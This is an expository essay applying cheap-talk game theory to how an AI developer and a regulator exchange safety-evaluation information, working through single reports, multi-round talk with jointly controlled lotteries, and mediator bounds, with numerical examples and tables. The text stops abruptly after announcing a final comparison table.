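# Repeated and staged cheap-talk disclosure of safety information between an AI developer and a regulator

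## The developer, the regulator and what each knows

Governments and the companies that build the most capable AI models need to exchange what they know about threats and about the models' dangers. Much of this information comes in briefings, emails and summaries of test results that the recipient cannot check. Game theorists call this kind of communication cheap talk, and since the early 1980s they have worked out when a listener can learn from it even though the speaker is free to lie. Their theory also covers conversations of several rounds and reports at intervals, so it is relevant to whether a developer should report its safety tests once, before release, or in stages as the model develops.

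Suppose a developer has run a dangerous-capability evaluation in chemistry on a new model, to test whether it can do something that could cause severe harm. The model gets about two-thirds of the hard questions right, and it sometimes flags a question as open to misuse but answers anyway. The developer's staff disagree about whether a novice could do anything dangerous with the answers. Real results are similar. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous uses, which Scale AI built with the US government's model-testing centre, CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). Scale tested roughly 30 models on them. The models were right about half the time, the best of them about 67%, and models that recognised a possible misuse still answered in most scenarios.

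The regulator has intelligence that a particular group wants to make something harmful and is stuck at one step. The developer has never heard of the group, and the regulator doesn't know that the developer's model is good at that step. If either knew what the other knows, the developer would put a safeguard on that step and the regulator would ask for a delay until the safeguard worked. Developers do sometimes delay releases because of their own evidence. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) recalls that Anthropic slowed the release of its model Mythos 5 because it found the model's cyber potential hazardous, and argues for a government "AI threat fusion center".

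### What each side holds

The developer knows its model's capabilities, how well the safeguards hold, and where they nearly failed. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list information that developers could usefully give a government, including current and upcoming training runs, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), "near misses" in which harm did not materialise, and occasions when a firm's own security or review procedures failed or went unused. Users, researchers and journalists can discover some of this after a model is released. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that they get no such chance with a system that only the company's own staff use. A regulator cannot reliably tell on its own which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the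 staff use them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same information asymmetry between developers and policymakers. It adds that firms have some legitimate reasons not to disclose information about training data, such as protecting intellectual property and model security. The asymmetry also extends to near misses. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, three US agencies have published ten practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The recommended steps include notifying the government, but the practices are voluntary.

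The regulator knows about threats. Kolt and colleagues give the example of national security experts who receive a report of new cyber or biological capabilities and propose further evaluations. They can do this well only if they know what real adversaries are after. A government body that tests many firms' models also knows whether one developer's worrying score is exceptional or matches what anyone can already get from a rival. That comparison matters to the developer because a safeguard that drives away customers adds little safety if a rival's model gives the same answer without one. Developers cannot count on finding the comparison in published reports. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, CAISSI abruptly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems operate, and Congress began to ask why in August 2026.

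The regulator also knows better than the developer, though not perfectly, how it will react to bad news. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (December 2026) compared three rival bills in the US Congress. One would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which they think would formalise what the Trump administration already does in effect. Another contains no binding federal safety standards. A developer with an ambiguous result has to guess whether reporting it will lead to a phone call or a blocked release.

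So each party holds part of the answer to the other's problem. *Strategic Information Exchange* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2018) models a two-sided structure like this. It has two unknown facts, or *states*, and each determines the right action for one of the players. In the simplest version, each player must guess the outcome of a coin toss that only the other has seen. In the AI case, one coin would be how dangerous the model is, which the regulator needs to know, and the other would be who would misuse it and how, which the developer needs to know. This application to AI is an inference, and the fit is loose because a developer cares a great deal about what the regulator does, while each player in the coin game cares only about what the other reveals.

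Rosenberg and colleagues also show that one player's secret information about the other's problem can be worthless to the other player. Suppose a player thinks the coin shows heads with probability 3/4, and the other player has a clue that is right two times in three. If the clue points to heads, the probability rises to 6/7; if it points to tails, it falls to 3/5. Heads remains the better guess either way, so the clue doesn't change what the player should guess. By the same reasoning, a threat briefing, however highly classified, has no value in exchange if it would not change the developer's safeguards.

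### Cheap talk, equilibrium and bias

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". If false statements are fined, the communication is no longer costless, because the message itself can cost the sender money. A contract that holds the sender to its word makes the communication binding. If the regulator can rerun the evaluation, it can check the sender's claims, and the exchange moves towards verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold evidence but not fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum.

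The wording of some developers' published safety policies is close to cheap talk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 50% for information sharing because its language was vague. The company wrote that it "may" engage governments, and that it would "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A regulator's promise of a mild response to early bad news is also cheap talk, unless something holds the agency to it.

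A cheap-talk message does not itself affect the speaker's payoff, but the listener's response does, and this can give the speaker a reason to tell the truth. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains this with a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and a firm that must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. In the first example, she does well only in the job that suits her, so she tells the truth and the firm believes her. In the second, she prefers the demanding job whatever her ability, so she would always claim high ability and the firm learns nothing from the claim.

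Their third example lies between these. Ability is now a matter of degree. Sally wants the firm to rate her somewhat above her true ability, because the pay is better, but not far above it, because she would end up in a job she cannot handle. The distance between her true ability and the rating she most wants is her *bias*, written b. If b is not too large, she can still tell the firm something about her ability, but not its exact level.

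A developer's position plausibly resembles this last example, although Farrell and Rabin wrote about hiring and applying their example to AI is an inference. A developer does not want its model to cause a disaster, and it would accept heavy restriction of a truly dangerous model. But delay hurts the developer in ways it does not hurt the regulator, so at any given level of danger the developer would prefer a somewhat lighter restriction than the regulator would. Here b is the distance between the restrictions the two would choose if both knew the state. If developers instead want to release regardless of the danger, Farrell and Rabin's second example fits better, and we would expect simple claims of safety to convey nothing.

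The claim that talk "can" inform is a claim about *equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Wolitzky (2024) gives three requirements for an equilibrium with one sender and one receiver in *Lecture 4*, the notes of a game theory course at MIT. The sender uses only messages that serve it best, given how the receiver will respond. The receiver takes the action that is best for it, given its beliefs. The receiver's beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from how the sender chooses its messages.

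There is always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Sally's first example has one. The firm gains 1 from a correct match in the demanding job and 3 from a correct match in the undemanding job. At even odds, the demanding job is worth 0.5 to the firm on average and the undemanding job 1.5, so a firm that ignores Sally always gives her the undemanding job. Sally then has nothing to gain from telling the truth, and if her message is uninformative, the firm is right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin call this outcome absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie.

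Their confidence may carry over less well to an agency that gets the same reassuring paragraphs from every company. A developer gains nothing by being candid if officials have stopped reading, and officials gain nothing by reading boilerplate, so neither side can make the reports useful again on its own.

### One decision or several

Cheap talk can take place over time in three ways that are easy to confuse, and a result proved for one may not hold for another.

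In *long cheap talk*, the parties exchange several rounds of messages before the receiver makes a single decision. A developer and an agency might meet four times in the month before a release, for example, before the agency sets its conditions once. Aumann and Hart (2003) proved in *Long Cheap Talk* that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private knowledge. Nobody acts between rounds, so neither party can reward or punish the other along the way, and any gain must come from the conversation itself.

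*Staged reporting* involves several decisions about one lasting fact. A developer reports on a finished model before its own staff start to use it, again before a limited release and again before general sale, and the agency may respond each time. The agency still knows at the last report what it learned at the first. The coin game of Rosenberg and colleagues has the same timing, since the coins are tossed once and the players guess repeatedly. They found that players exchange no information when they know which round is the last, because nobody wants to be the last to give. When the game has no fixed end and the players are patient, they can exchange almost all their information. The game resembles staged reporting but does not model it, because its players cannot talk and inform each other only through actions that lower their own payoffs.

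Treating the safety fact as fixed across reports is an idealisation. Kwon and Casper observe that companies can keep retraining the AI systems they use internally and connecting them to other systems, so the model described in the third report may differ somewhat from the one described in the first.

In *repeated reporting*, each report covers new facts, as when a developer reports every quarter on the model it has just finished. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a sender who reports on a changing state and never sees what the receiver does. The receiver cannot check any single message, but it can count how often each message is sent. Suppose both sides expect about three models in ten to deserve the label "dangerous", independently of one another, and a developer uses the label at most once in 20 reports. An honest developer would do that by chance less than one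 time in a hundred. Jain shows that this kind of monitoring can discipline a patient sender. Staged reporting doesn't allow it, because five reports on one model all concern the same fact, so the regulator can't compare their frequencies with an expected rate.

Staged and repeated reporting both depend on how much the parties care about the future. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Suppose a developer would lose 1 in every later period if the regulator stopped trusting it. In today's terms, that loss is δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 when δ = 0.9 and 1 when δ = 0.5. If lying would gain the developer 2 today, it would be better off lying when δ = 0.5 but not when δ = 0.9.

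Such patience depends on the regulator's staff staying long enough to remember how the developer behaved. CAISSI hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, América TeVé reports, and his successor resigned after a few months. A developer might reasonably give less weight to its reputation with an office that changes directors this often.

### The running example

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, introduced the model that most later work builds on, and a simple version of it serves for worked numbers. Let θ be the danger of a new model, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as dangerous as such a model could be). The developer knows θ. The regulator knows only that θ is uniform on [0,1], so that every value is equally likely. The developer sends a message, and the regulator then chooses a restriction y, from 0 (free release) to 1 (no release). Each side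 wants to keep its own loss small:

- regulator's loss: (y − θ)²
- developer's loss: (y − θ + b)²

The regulator's best restriction is y = θ and the developer's is y = θ − b, weaker by b. (Where θ is smaller than b the formula gives a negative number, which means that the developer would like no restriction at all.) Wolitzky's version has a sender who wants a higher action than the receiver does; here the sign is reversed, which changes the direction of the bias and nothing else. Because losses are squared, an error twice as large costs four times as much. With b = 0.1 and a model of danger θ = 0.6, the losses are:

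| Restriction y | Regulator's loss | Developer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The two sides disagree about whether 0.5 or 0.6 is right, but both consider 0.1 and 0.9 much worse, so the developer wants to mislead the regulator only slightly.

If the parties babble, the regulator sets y = 0.5 for every model. Its average loss is then 1/12, about 0.083, and the developer's is 0.093. If the regulator knew θ, the losses would fall to 0 and 0.01. Before either side knows how dangerous the model is, both would therefore prefer the regulator to be fully informed. But if the regulator believed every number it heard, a developer with θ = 0.6 would report 0.5, so exact honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium. A single report can convey only part of what the developer knows, and how much depends on b.

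The example is deliberately simple. Its developer knows θ exactly, while real tests are noisy. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, in Business Standard, cites a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. When tests are noisy, an outsider may be unable to tell an honest mistake from a lie. The regulator in the example has no private information, so the two-sided exchange needs a different model. Danger is a single number, although an AI model may be harmless in biology but dangerous in cyberattacks. Both sides also know b, though any real regulator would know less about a company's incentives.

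There is also only one developer. With several, a regulator can compare their reports. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics lists advice from additional experts, longer communication and contracts as ways for a decision maker to get better information. Comparing reports helps less directly when each firm reports on its own model, because the reports then concern different facts.

The formula also leaves out politics, since it assumes that the agency wants the restriction to match the danger. Former officials told the Associated Press, in the story that América TeVé carried, that a White House office had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally, and critics fear that the executive may alter or suppress the centre's findings in deference to the industry. If they are right, y depends on more than the regulator's beliefs about θ, and a developer's candid report may change those beliefs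 without changing the restriction.

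## What a single report can convey

A regulator that knows the developer will understate the danger cannot settle on a correction, because the developer would respond to any correction it expected by understating more. Suppose that b = 0.2 in the running example and that the new model has danger θ = 0.6, so the developer wants a restriction of 0.4. A regulator that expected the developer to report 0.4 would add 0.2 to whatever number it heard. But a developer that expected this correction would report 0.2, and the regulator would then need to add 0.4. Whatever the correction, the developer gains by understating by 0.2 more than the regulator allows for.

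Changing the wording doesn't help. If the regulator could work out θ exactly from the developer's messages, in any code, it would set y = θ, and a developer with danger 0.6 would send the message for 0.4. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) gives Sobel and Crawford's general result that the sender can reveal everything in equilibrium only if b = 0.

### Intervals and cut-offs

Suppose the developer has two messages, and the regulator responds to the milder one with a restriction of 0.3 and to the graver one with 0.8. The developer wants a restriction of θ − 0.2, where θ is the danger, and sends the message that brings the restriction closer to that. The halfway point between the two restrictions is 0.55, so the developer sends the milder message when θ is below 0.75 and the graver one when it is above. The regulator therefore learns only which of these two intervals θ lies in. These restrictions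 are not an equilibrium, because a regulator that hears the graver message, and so knows that θ is between 0.75 and 1, would choose 0.875 instead of 0.8.

To find the equilibrium, let c be the cut-off between the two intervals. After the milder message the regulator knows that θ lies between 0 and c, and sets y = c/2. After the graver one it sets y = (1 + c)/2. The borderline developer, whose model has danger exactly c, must be indifferent, since otherwise developers just to one side of the cut-off would switch messages. The restriction it wants, c − b, must then lie halfway between the other two:

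c − b = ½[c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ + 2b.

With b = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.9 and the restrictions are 0.45 and 0.95. The developer at the cut-off wants a restriction of 0.7, which is 0.25 away from each.

When θ is uniform on an interval of length ℓ and the regulator picks the midpoint, its average loss is ℓ²/12. Nine models in ten fall in the lower interval, so the overall loss is 0.9 × 0.81/12 + 0.1 × 0.01/12, or about 0.061, compared with 0.083 under babbling. The developer's loss also falls, from 0.123 to 0.101, because the two sides' average losses differ by b² in any equilibrium of this game, as Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) note in *Straight Talk*.

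In the standard papers the bias runs the other way, so the cut-off is 0.1 instead of this example's 0.9. For instance, *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the cut-off as ½(1 − 4b). Measuring safety instead of danger turns the standard version into this one.

Smaller biases allow more messages. If the borderline developer at every cut-off is indifferent, each interval is shorter than the one below it by 4b. The lengths of N intervals add up to 1, so the shortest, at the dangerous end, has length (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N. An equilibrium with N intervals exists only if this is positive:

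2N(N − 1)b < 1.

*On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives a formula for all the cut-offs at once. In its mirrored form, cut-off number i is i/N + 2bi(N − i). Adding up the losses over the intervals gives the regulator's expected loss:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the regulator would lose with N equal intervals, and the second is the extra cost of their unequal lengths.

| b | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Regulator's loss |
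|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26, 0.49, 0.67, 0.81, 0.91, 0.98 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

Wolitzky proves that every equilibrium has this interval form and that the number of intervals is limited. In the running example, the number is limited because neighbouring restrictions must be at least 2b apart. The harsher restriction lies above the cut-off, because every model it applies to does, and the halfway point between the two restrictions lies b below the cut-off. The harsher restriction is therefore at least b above the halfway point, and the milder one is equally far below it. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that interval equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

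### Warnings and reassurance

At b = 0.2 the regulator can trust a grave warning from a developer that wants leniency, because a developer whose model's danger is below 0.9 prefers a restriction of 0.45 to one of 0.95. Reassurance carries much less information. The milder message covers nine models in ten, including moderately dangerous ones, and lowers the restriction only from 0.5 to 0.45. After the milder message, the regulator still expects a loss of 0.0675, about four-fifths of what it would expect with no report.

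The worst mistakes happen just below the cut-off. A model with danger 0.88 gets a restriction of 0.45, which is far too weak for both sides. The developer wants 0.68, and the regulator would choose 0.88 if it knew the danger. The developer would prefer 0.88 to 0.45, but it has no credible way to report an intermediate level of danger. Suppose the regulator answered the graver message with 0.88 instead of 0.95. Every developer whose model has danger above 0.865 would then send that message, the average danger of those models would be 0.93, and the regulator would want to raise the restriction to 0.93. Some developers would then go back to the milder message, the average would rise to 0.946, and the restriction would gradually return to 0.95.

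Communication stops at b = 1/4 because, from there upwards, even the developer of the most dangerous possible model (θ = 1) gains nothing by admitting the danger. If the regulator ignores all messages, this developer gets 0.5. If it could confess convincingly, it would get 1. With b = 0.2 it wants 0.8, which is closer to 1, so it would rather confess. With b = 0.3 it wants 0.7, which is closer to 0.5, so it prefers to be taken for average.

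Babbling remains possible at b = 0.2 alongside the two-message equilibrium, and the same thought experiment helps to choose between them. Wolitzky describes a test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that rejects any equilibrium in which the developer with the worst model would want to confess. At b = 0.2, babbling fails the test and the two-message equilibrium passes, because 0.95 is closer than 1 to the 0.8 that this developer wants. In the uniform example, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes, and both sides also prefer it in advance. This makes it the natural prediction, though a real agency and a real company may still end up in the babbling equilibrium.

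The limit of 1/4 applies to one message that arrives exactly as the developer sent it. Chen and colleagues report that a second round of talk raises it to 1/√8, about 0.35. Blume and colleagues found that errors in transmission can help too. If random messages that look like grave warnings sometimes replace the intended ones, the regulator responds to such warnings a little less harshly, and developers become more willing to send them. At b = 0.1, an error rate of 1 in 126 makes three intervals possible and lowers the regulator's loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300, even after counting the harm from the errors. This gain is very small, and the regulator would have to put up with false alarms to get it.

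Senders in experiments often reveal more than these equilibria allow. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory studies in which people did so, and reports the same result for AI language models. Eight models were each given the true state, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a message. On a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation, the best equilibrium at b = 0.12 scores 0.18. The models' messages averaged 0.82, excluding one model that kept breaking the required format. The models mostly stated the truth plus their bias, and a receiver who knows this can subtract the bias. The receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages, so exaggeration gained the models nothing. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The finding is weak evidence about companies, which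 have more at stake and more time to think, but it suggests that a regulator may learn more than the table predicts from people who have not worked out their best strategy.

### A developer that always wants clearance

So far the regulator could choose any restriction between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that it can only clear a model or halt it, and that the developer wants clearance whatever its tests show. Wolitzky lists this among the games in which communication fails completely. If two messages in use led to different probabilities of clearance, every developer would send the one with the higher probability, so all messages in use must lead to the same probability. If that probability is 0 or 1, the regulator makes the same decision after every message and could do so without reading the report. If it lies in between, the regulator must be indifferent between clearing and halting after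 every message, since otherwise it would not leave the decision to chance, and it would do just as well by clearing every model without reading the report. The report is therefore worthless to the regulator in every case. The developer can still truthfully pass on details, but only details that don't help the regulator decide.

This also hurts the developer. Suppose three models in ten are dangerous, and the regulator's loss is 4 if it clears a dangerous model and 1 if it halts a safe one. Its average loss is 0.7 from halting every model and 1.2 from clearing every model, so it halts them all. Seven models in ten are safe, but nothing their developers could say would get them cleared.

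*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* shows how a two-action game of this kind fits the earlier formula. The sender's bias is 0 when the state is good and 1, the full width of the scale, when the state is bad. In the AI case, the developer and the regulator would want the same decision on a safe model and opposite decisions on a dangerous one.

A second kind of danger can make the developer's report informative again. Wolitzky takes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller knows what each of two goods is worth to a buyer and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. The seller can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, a developer that wants clearance however dangerous its model is might still credibly tell a regulator with few testers to check for cyberattack risks before biological ones. This analogy is an inference,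 and the result may be fragile, because Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria survive small changes in the sender's preferences. For example, a developer that earns most of its money from programmers may point the testers to biology even when cyberattacks are the greater danger.

### Which case fits a real developer

How much a single report can convey depends on how much the developer itself would lose in a disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model is worth $100 million to the developer and the same to society. A disaster would cost the developer $5 billion in damages, lost customers and harm to its own staff and property, and would cost society $50 billion. The developer then wants a halt if the chance of disaster is above 2%, and the regulator wants one if it is above 0.2%. Only an extreme warning, of a chance above 2%, is credible, because the developer would then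 want a halt too. When the developer reports a lower chance, the regulator will clear the model only if the average chance for such models is below 0.2%. If most of them are far safer than that, the report is useful even though the regulator can only clear or halt the model.

Now suppose that the developer would lose less than $100 million even if disaster were certain. It would want clearance whatever its tests showed, and the regulator would learn nothing useful from its report. Liability law can increase what a developer stands to lose, but only up to the value of what the company owns. A developer with $1 billion to lose instead of $5 billion would want a halt only if the probability of disaster were above 10%. Liability and reputational damage also depend on someone tracing the harm to the model, which may be harder after an anonymous cyberattack than after an accident in the company's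 own systems. A developer that would itself suffer in a general catastrophe has less reason to hold back if it expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model a month later. These are inferences from the theory, not findings about particular firms. Hersman's account of Anthropic slowing Mythos 5 is evidence that some test results would make at least one developer want to delay release.

Small penalties for false reports would change little. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, gave the sender a second channel in which misreporting is penalized, and found that the results approach those of pure cheap talk as the penalty shrinks. Heavier penalties, such as distrust of the developer's later reports, can have a larger effect.

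A regulator may not know whether a developer is biased. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Morgan and Stocken (2003) with this kind of uncertainty, in which an unbiased sender can reveal the state exactly at one end of the scale. In the running example, that is the dangerous end, so an unbiased developer could tell the regulator precisely how dangerous a very dangerous AI model is. Its honest reports of low danger would remain imprecise, because a biased developer would have reason to copy them.

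## Several rounds of talk before one decision

When b = 0.3 in the running example, a single report conveys no information. Aumann and Hart's result suggests that long cheap talk can still help, and two rounds of talk before the decision can lower the regulator's loss from 0.083 to about 0.079. This small gain depends on an unusual procedure.

A second round of talk matters only if something happens between the rounds that the developer cannot foresee when it chooses its first message. Otherwise, a developer that makes four statements in a row could put all four in one letter, and the agency would learn just as much. The letter could also answer any questions from the agency that the developer can predict.

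To decide by coin toss whether to go on talking, the two sides need a coin that neither of them controls. If the agency tossed the coin in private, it would be tempted to lie about the result, because it usually wants to hear more once the developer has said something informative.

### The jointly controlled lottery

Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, traces the solution to work that Aumann, Maschler and Stearns did for the US disarmament agency in the 1960s. In a *jointly controlled lottery*, each side picks 1 or 2 at random, and both announce their numbers at the same time. Talk stops if the numbers match and continues if they differ.

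Neither side can rig this lottery alone. If the developer picks 1 or 2 with equal probability, the chance of a match is 1/2 whatever the agency announces, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Each side therefore gains nothing by picking differently, so random picking is an equilibrium. The announcements must be simultaneous, for example in sealed envelopes opened together, because an agency that heard the developer's number first could choose the outcome.

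The same method works for any odds. For example, each side could pick a whole number from 0 to 999, and the two could add their numbers and keep the last three digits. Picks of 700 and 450 add up to 1,150, which gives 150. As long as one side picks at random, every result from 0 to 999 is equally likely. If talk stops whenever the result is below 864, it stops with probability 0.864.

### How a lottery makes a developer admit danger

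Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, extended Sobel and Crawford's model to conversations of several rounds. They found two kinds of equilibrium that use a lottery. The simpler one works for small biases, and Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, describe how to construct it. With b = 0.1 and the scale reversed to measure danger, it runs as follows:

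1. The developer says whether the model's danger is above 0.8. If it is, talk ends and the regulator sets a restriction of 0.9.
2. If the danger is below 0.8, the two sides hold a lottery. With probability 4/9 talk stops, and the regulator sets 0.4, the midpoint between 0 and 0.8.
3. With probability 5/9 talk goes on. The developer says whether the danger is above or below 0.6, and the regulator sets 0.7 or 0.3.

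A developer whose model has danger 0.8 wants a restriction of 0.7. If talk always continued, this developer could deny that the danger was above 0.8, then say that it was above 0.6, and get exactly the 0.7 it wants. Developers with somewhat more dangerous models would do the same, so the equilibrium would collapse.

The lottery makes it risky to deny the danger, because with probability 4/9 talk stops and the restriction is 0.4, which is too weak even for the developer. The developer's expected loss from denying the danger is 4/9 × 0.3² = 0.04, the same as its loss from admitting it (0.2² = 0.04). Developers with more dangerous models lose more from a restriction of 0.4, so they prefer to admit the danger.

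The regulator's loss falls from 0.0308 with the best single report to 0.0300. Blume and colleagues got the same figure from random errors in transmission, for a similar reason. In both cases, chance weakens the link between what the developer says and what the regulator does.

### When a single report conveys nothing

Krishna and Morgan's other equilibrium works at larger biases, including those above 1/4, where a single report is useless. In the first round, developers with middling models identify themselves, and talk ends. Developers whose models are very safe or very dangerous say only that their model is extreme. The two sides then hold a lottery to determine whether talk continues. If it does, these developers say which extreme they mean; otherwise, the regulator has to decide without knowing.

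Chen and colleagues give the conditions for this equilibrium. Let the middling models be those with danger between l and h, and let λ be the probability that the lottery stops the talk. The regulator always chooses the average danger of the models it might be facing:

- after "middling": m = (l + h)/2
- after "extreme", if talk stops: e = (l² + 1 − h²)/(2(l + 1 − h))
- after "extreme", if talk goes on: l/2 for a very safe model, (1 + h)/2 for a very dangerous one

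The developers at both cut-offs must be indifferent between calling their models middling and calling them extreme. A developer with danger θ wants θ − b, so the conditions are:

(m − h + b)² = λ(e − h + b)² + (1 − λ)((1 + h)/2 − h + b)²

(m − l + b)² = λ(e − l + b)² + (1 − λ)(l/2 − l + b)²

These are two equations in three unknowns, so there are many solutions. For b = 0.3, one of them is approximately l = 0.041, h = 0.95 and λ = 0.864. (In the papers, where the bias runs the other way, the same cut-offs are 0.05 and 0.959.) It gives these restrictions:

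| Developer's message | Danger of the model | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| "Middling" | 0.041 to 0.95 | 0.496 |
| "Extreme", and talk stops | below 0.041 or above 0.95 | 0.545 |
| "Extreme", then "very safe" | below 0.041 | 0.02 |
| "Extreme", then "very dangerous" | above 0.95 | 0.975 |

The developer at the upper cut-off wants 0.65. If it says "middling", it gets 0.496 and loses 0.024. If it says "extreme", it gets 0.545 with probability 0.864 and 0.975 with probability 0.136, so its expected loss is 0.864 × 0.011 + 0.136 × 0.106, which is also 0.024. The developer at the lower cut-off loses 0.569 either way.

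Developers of very safe and very dangerous models send the same message because they want opposite outcomes from the lottery. The developer of a very dangerous model hopes that talk will stop, since a restriction of 0.545 is closer than 0.496 to what it wants, and it accepts a small risk of a 0.975 restriction in return. The developer of a very safe model hopes that talk will continue, because it can then get almost no restriction, and it accepts a likely restriction of 0.545 for that chance. A developer with a middling model likes neither prospect. For example, if its model has danger 0.6, it wants a restriction of 0.3 and loses 0.038 by telling the truth, but its expected loss would be 0.062 if it said "extreme" and then "very safe".

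If talk continues, these developers tell the truth in the second round because the two remaining groups are so far apart. The developer of a very dangerous model wants a decision of at least 0.65, so 0.975 is bad for it but 0.02 is much worse. A bias of 0.3 is enough to make it claim 0.5 when the truth is 1, but not enough to make it claim 0.

The regulator's expected loss in this solution is 0.0803, compared with 0.0833 when it ignores all messages. Almost all of the gain comes from the 1.2% of models whose developers say "extreme" and then get to say which extreme they mean. A numerical search over this family of equilibria finds the lowest loss near l = 0.023, h = 0.964 and λ = 0.74. That loss is about 0.079, or about 5% lower than when the regulator ignores all messages.

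This kind of equilibrium disappears when b exceeds 1/√8, or about 0.354. Chen and colleagues explain the limit by letting the two extreme groups shrink to nothing. The middling restriction is then 0.5, and the two indifference conditions give

λ = 4b²/(1 − 4b²).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so 8b² can be at most 1. At the limit, λ reaches 1 and talk never continues.

### Longer conversations

Aumann and Hart described every outcome that a conversation of any length can produce when only one side has the information. Forges explains that their description uses two kinds of step. In a message step, the listener's beliefs change, but the speaker must expect the same payoff from every message it might send. In a lottery step, the beliefs stay the same and the speaker's expected payoff changes. The developer at the upper cut-off above expects to lose 0.024 whichever message it sends. The lottery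 then changes this expected loss to 0.011 or 0.106 without telling the regulator anything about the model. Any equilibrium of a long conversation alternates between the two kinds of step, possibly without a fixed end.

Their theorem covers games with finitely many states and actions, so it does not formally apply to the running example, where danger can take any value between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues therefore studied a simpler kind of conversation, which they call *straight talk*. In each round, the sender chooses between two messages, at least one of which ends the talk. If the sender chooses a message that doesn't end the talk, a lottery may still end it.

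One of their examples has three rounds and b = 1/4. Developers whose models fall between 0.03 and 0.922 on the danger scale identify themselves first, which ends the talk. For the others, a lottery stops the talk with probability 0.54. If talk continues, developers with models between 0.01 and 0.03 identify themselves. A second lottery then stops the talk with probability 0.006. If talk continues again, the remaining developers say whether their models are below 0.01 or above 0.922. The extra round separates very safe models from slightly less safe ones.

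Chen and colleagues prove that, for b between 1/8 and 1/√8, each additional round improves the best straight-talk equilibrium. But all the rounds after the second together add at most about 0.00003 to either side's expected payoff, even if there are infinitely many. That is less than a hundredth of what the second round adds at b = 0.3. The result covers only straight talk in the uniform example, and they only conjecture that no other two-round conversation does better than Krishna and Morgan's.

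For biases below 1/8, two rounds achieve as much as any amount of talk can. Parties whose interests are closer therefore don't need longer conversations, although they can use more messages in a single report. Applying this to AI is an inference, but if it holds, a developer and an agency that roughly agree would gain nothing from a third round, and those with a larger conflict would gain almost nothing.

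Length can matter much more in other games. Forges devised one in which an employer must choose a job for a candidate whose tastes it doesn't know. Whatever those tastes are, the candidate does far better if the conversation has no deadline. The conversation always ends eventually, but no fixed number of rounds is enough to reproduce the outcome. Krishna (2004), in *Extended Conversations in Sender-Receiver Games*, found that a limited number of rounds can achieve everything talk can in finite games that satisfy a certain geometric condition. A planned release date sets a deadline, so outcomes that need open-ended talk may be out of reach for a developer and an agency. But a single decision about one level of danger looks more like the running example, where a deadline does little harm, than like the job interview.

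### The most that talk could achieve

Goltsman and colleagues found a limit on what any amount of talk can do in the uniform example. They supposed that the two sides use a *mediator*, a neutral third party who hears the sender in private and then recommends an action to the receiver, who is free to ignore it. A mediator can reproduce any equilibrium of a direct conversation, so talk can never do better than the best mediator. They proved that even with a mediator the receiver's loss is at least

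b(1 − b)/3.

The proof shows that the receiver's loss depends only on how well the equilibrium treats the sender at one end of the scale. In the running example, this is the developer of the most dangerous possible model, and the relation works out as

regulator's loss = b(1 − b)/3 + L/3,

where L is that developer's own expected loss. If the regulator ignores all messages at b = 0.3, this developer wants 0.7 and gets 0.5, so L is 0.04 and the regulator's loss is 0.07 + 0.013 = 0.083. The regulator does best when the developer of the most dangerous model gets exactly the restriction it wants, because developers are then most willing to admit danger.

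The table compares the lowest losses. The two-round figures for b = 0.2 and 0.3 come from numerical searches over Krishna and Morgan's equilibria.

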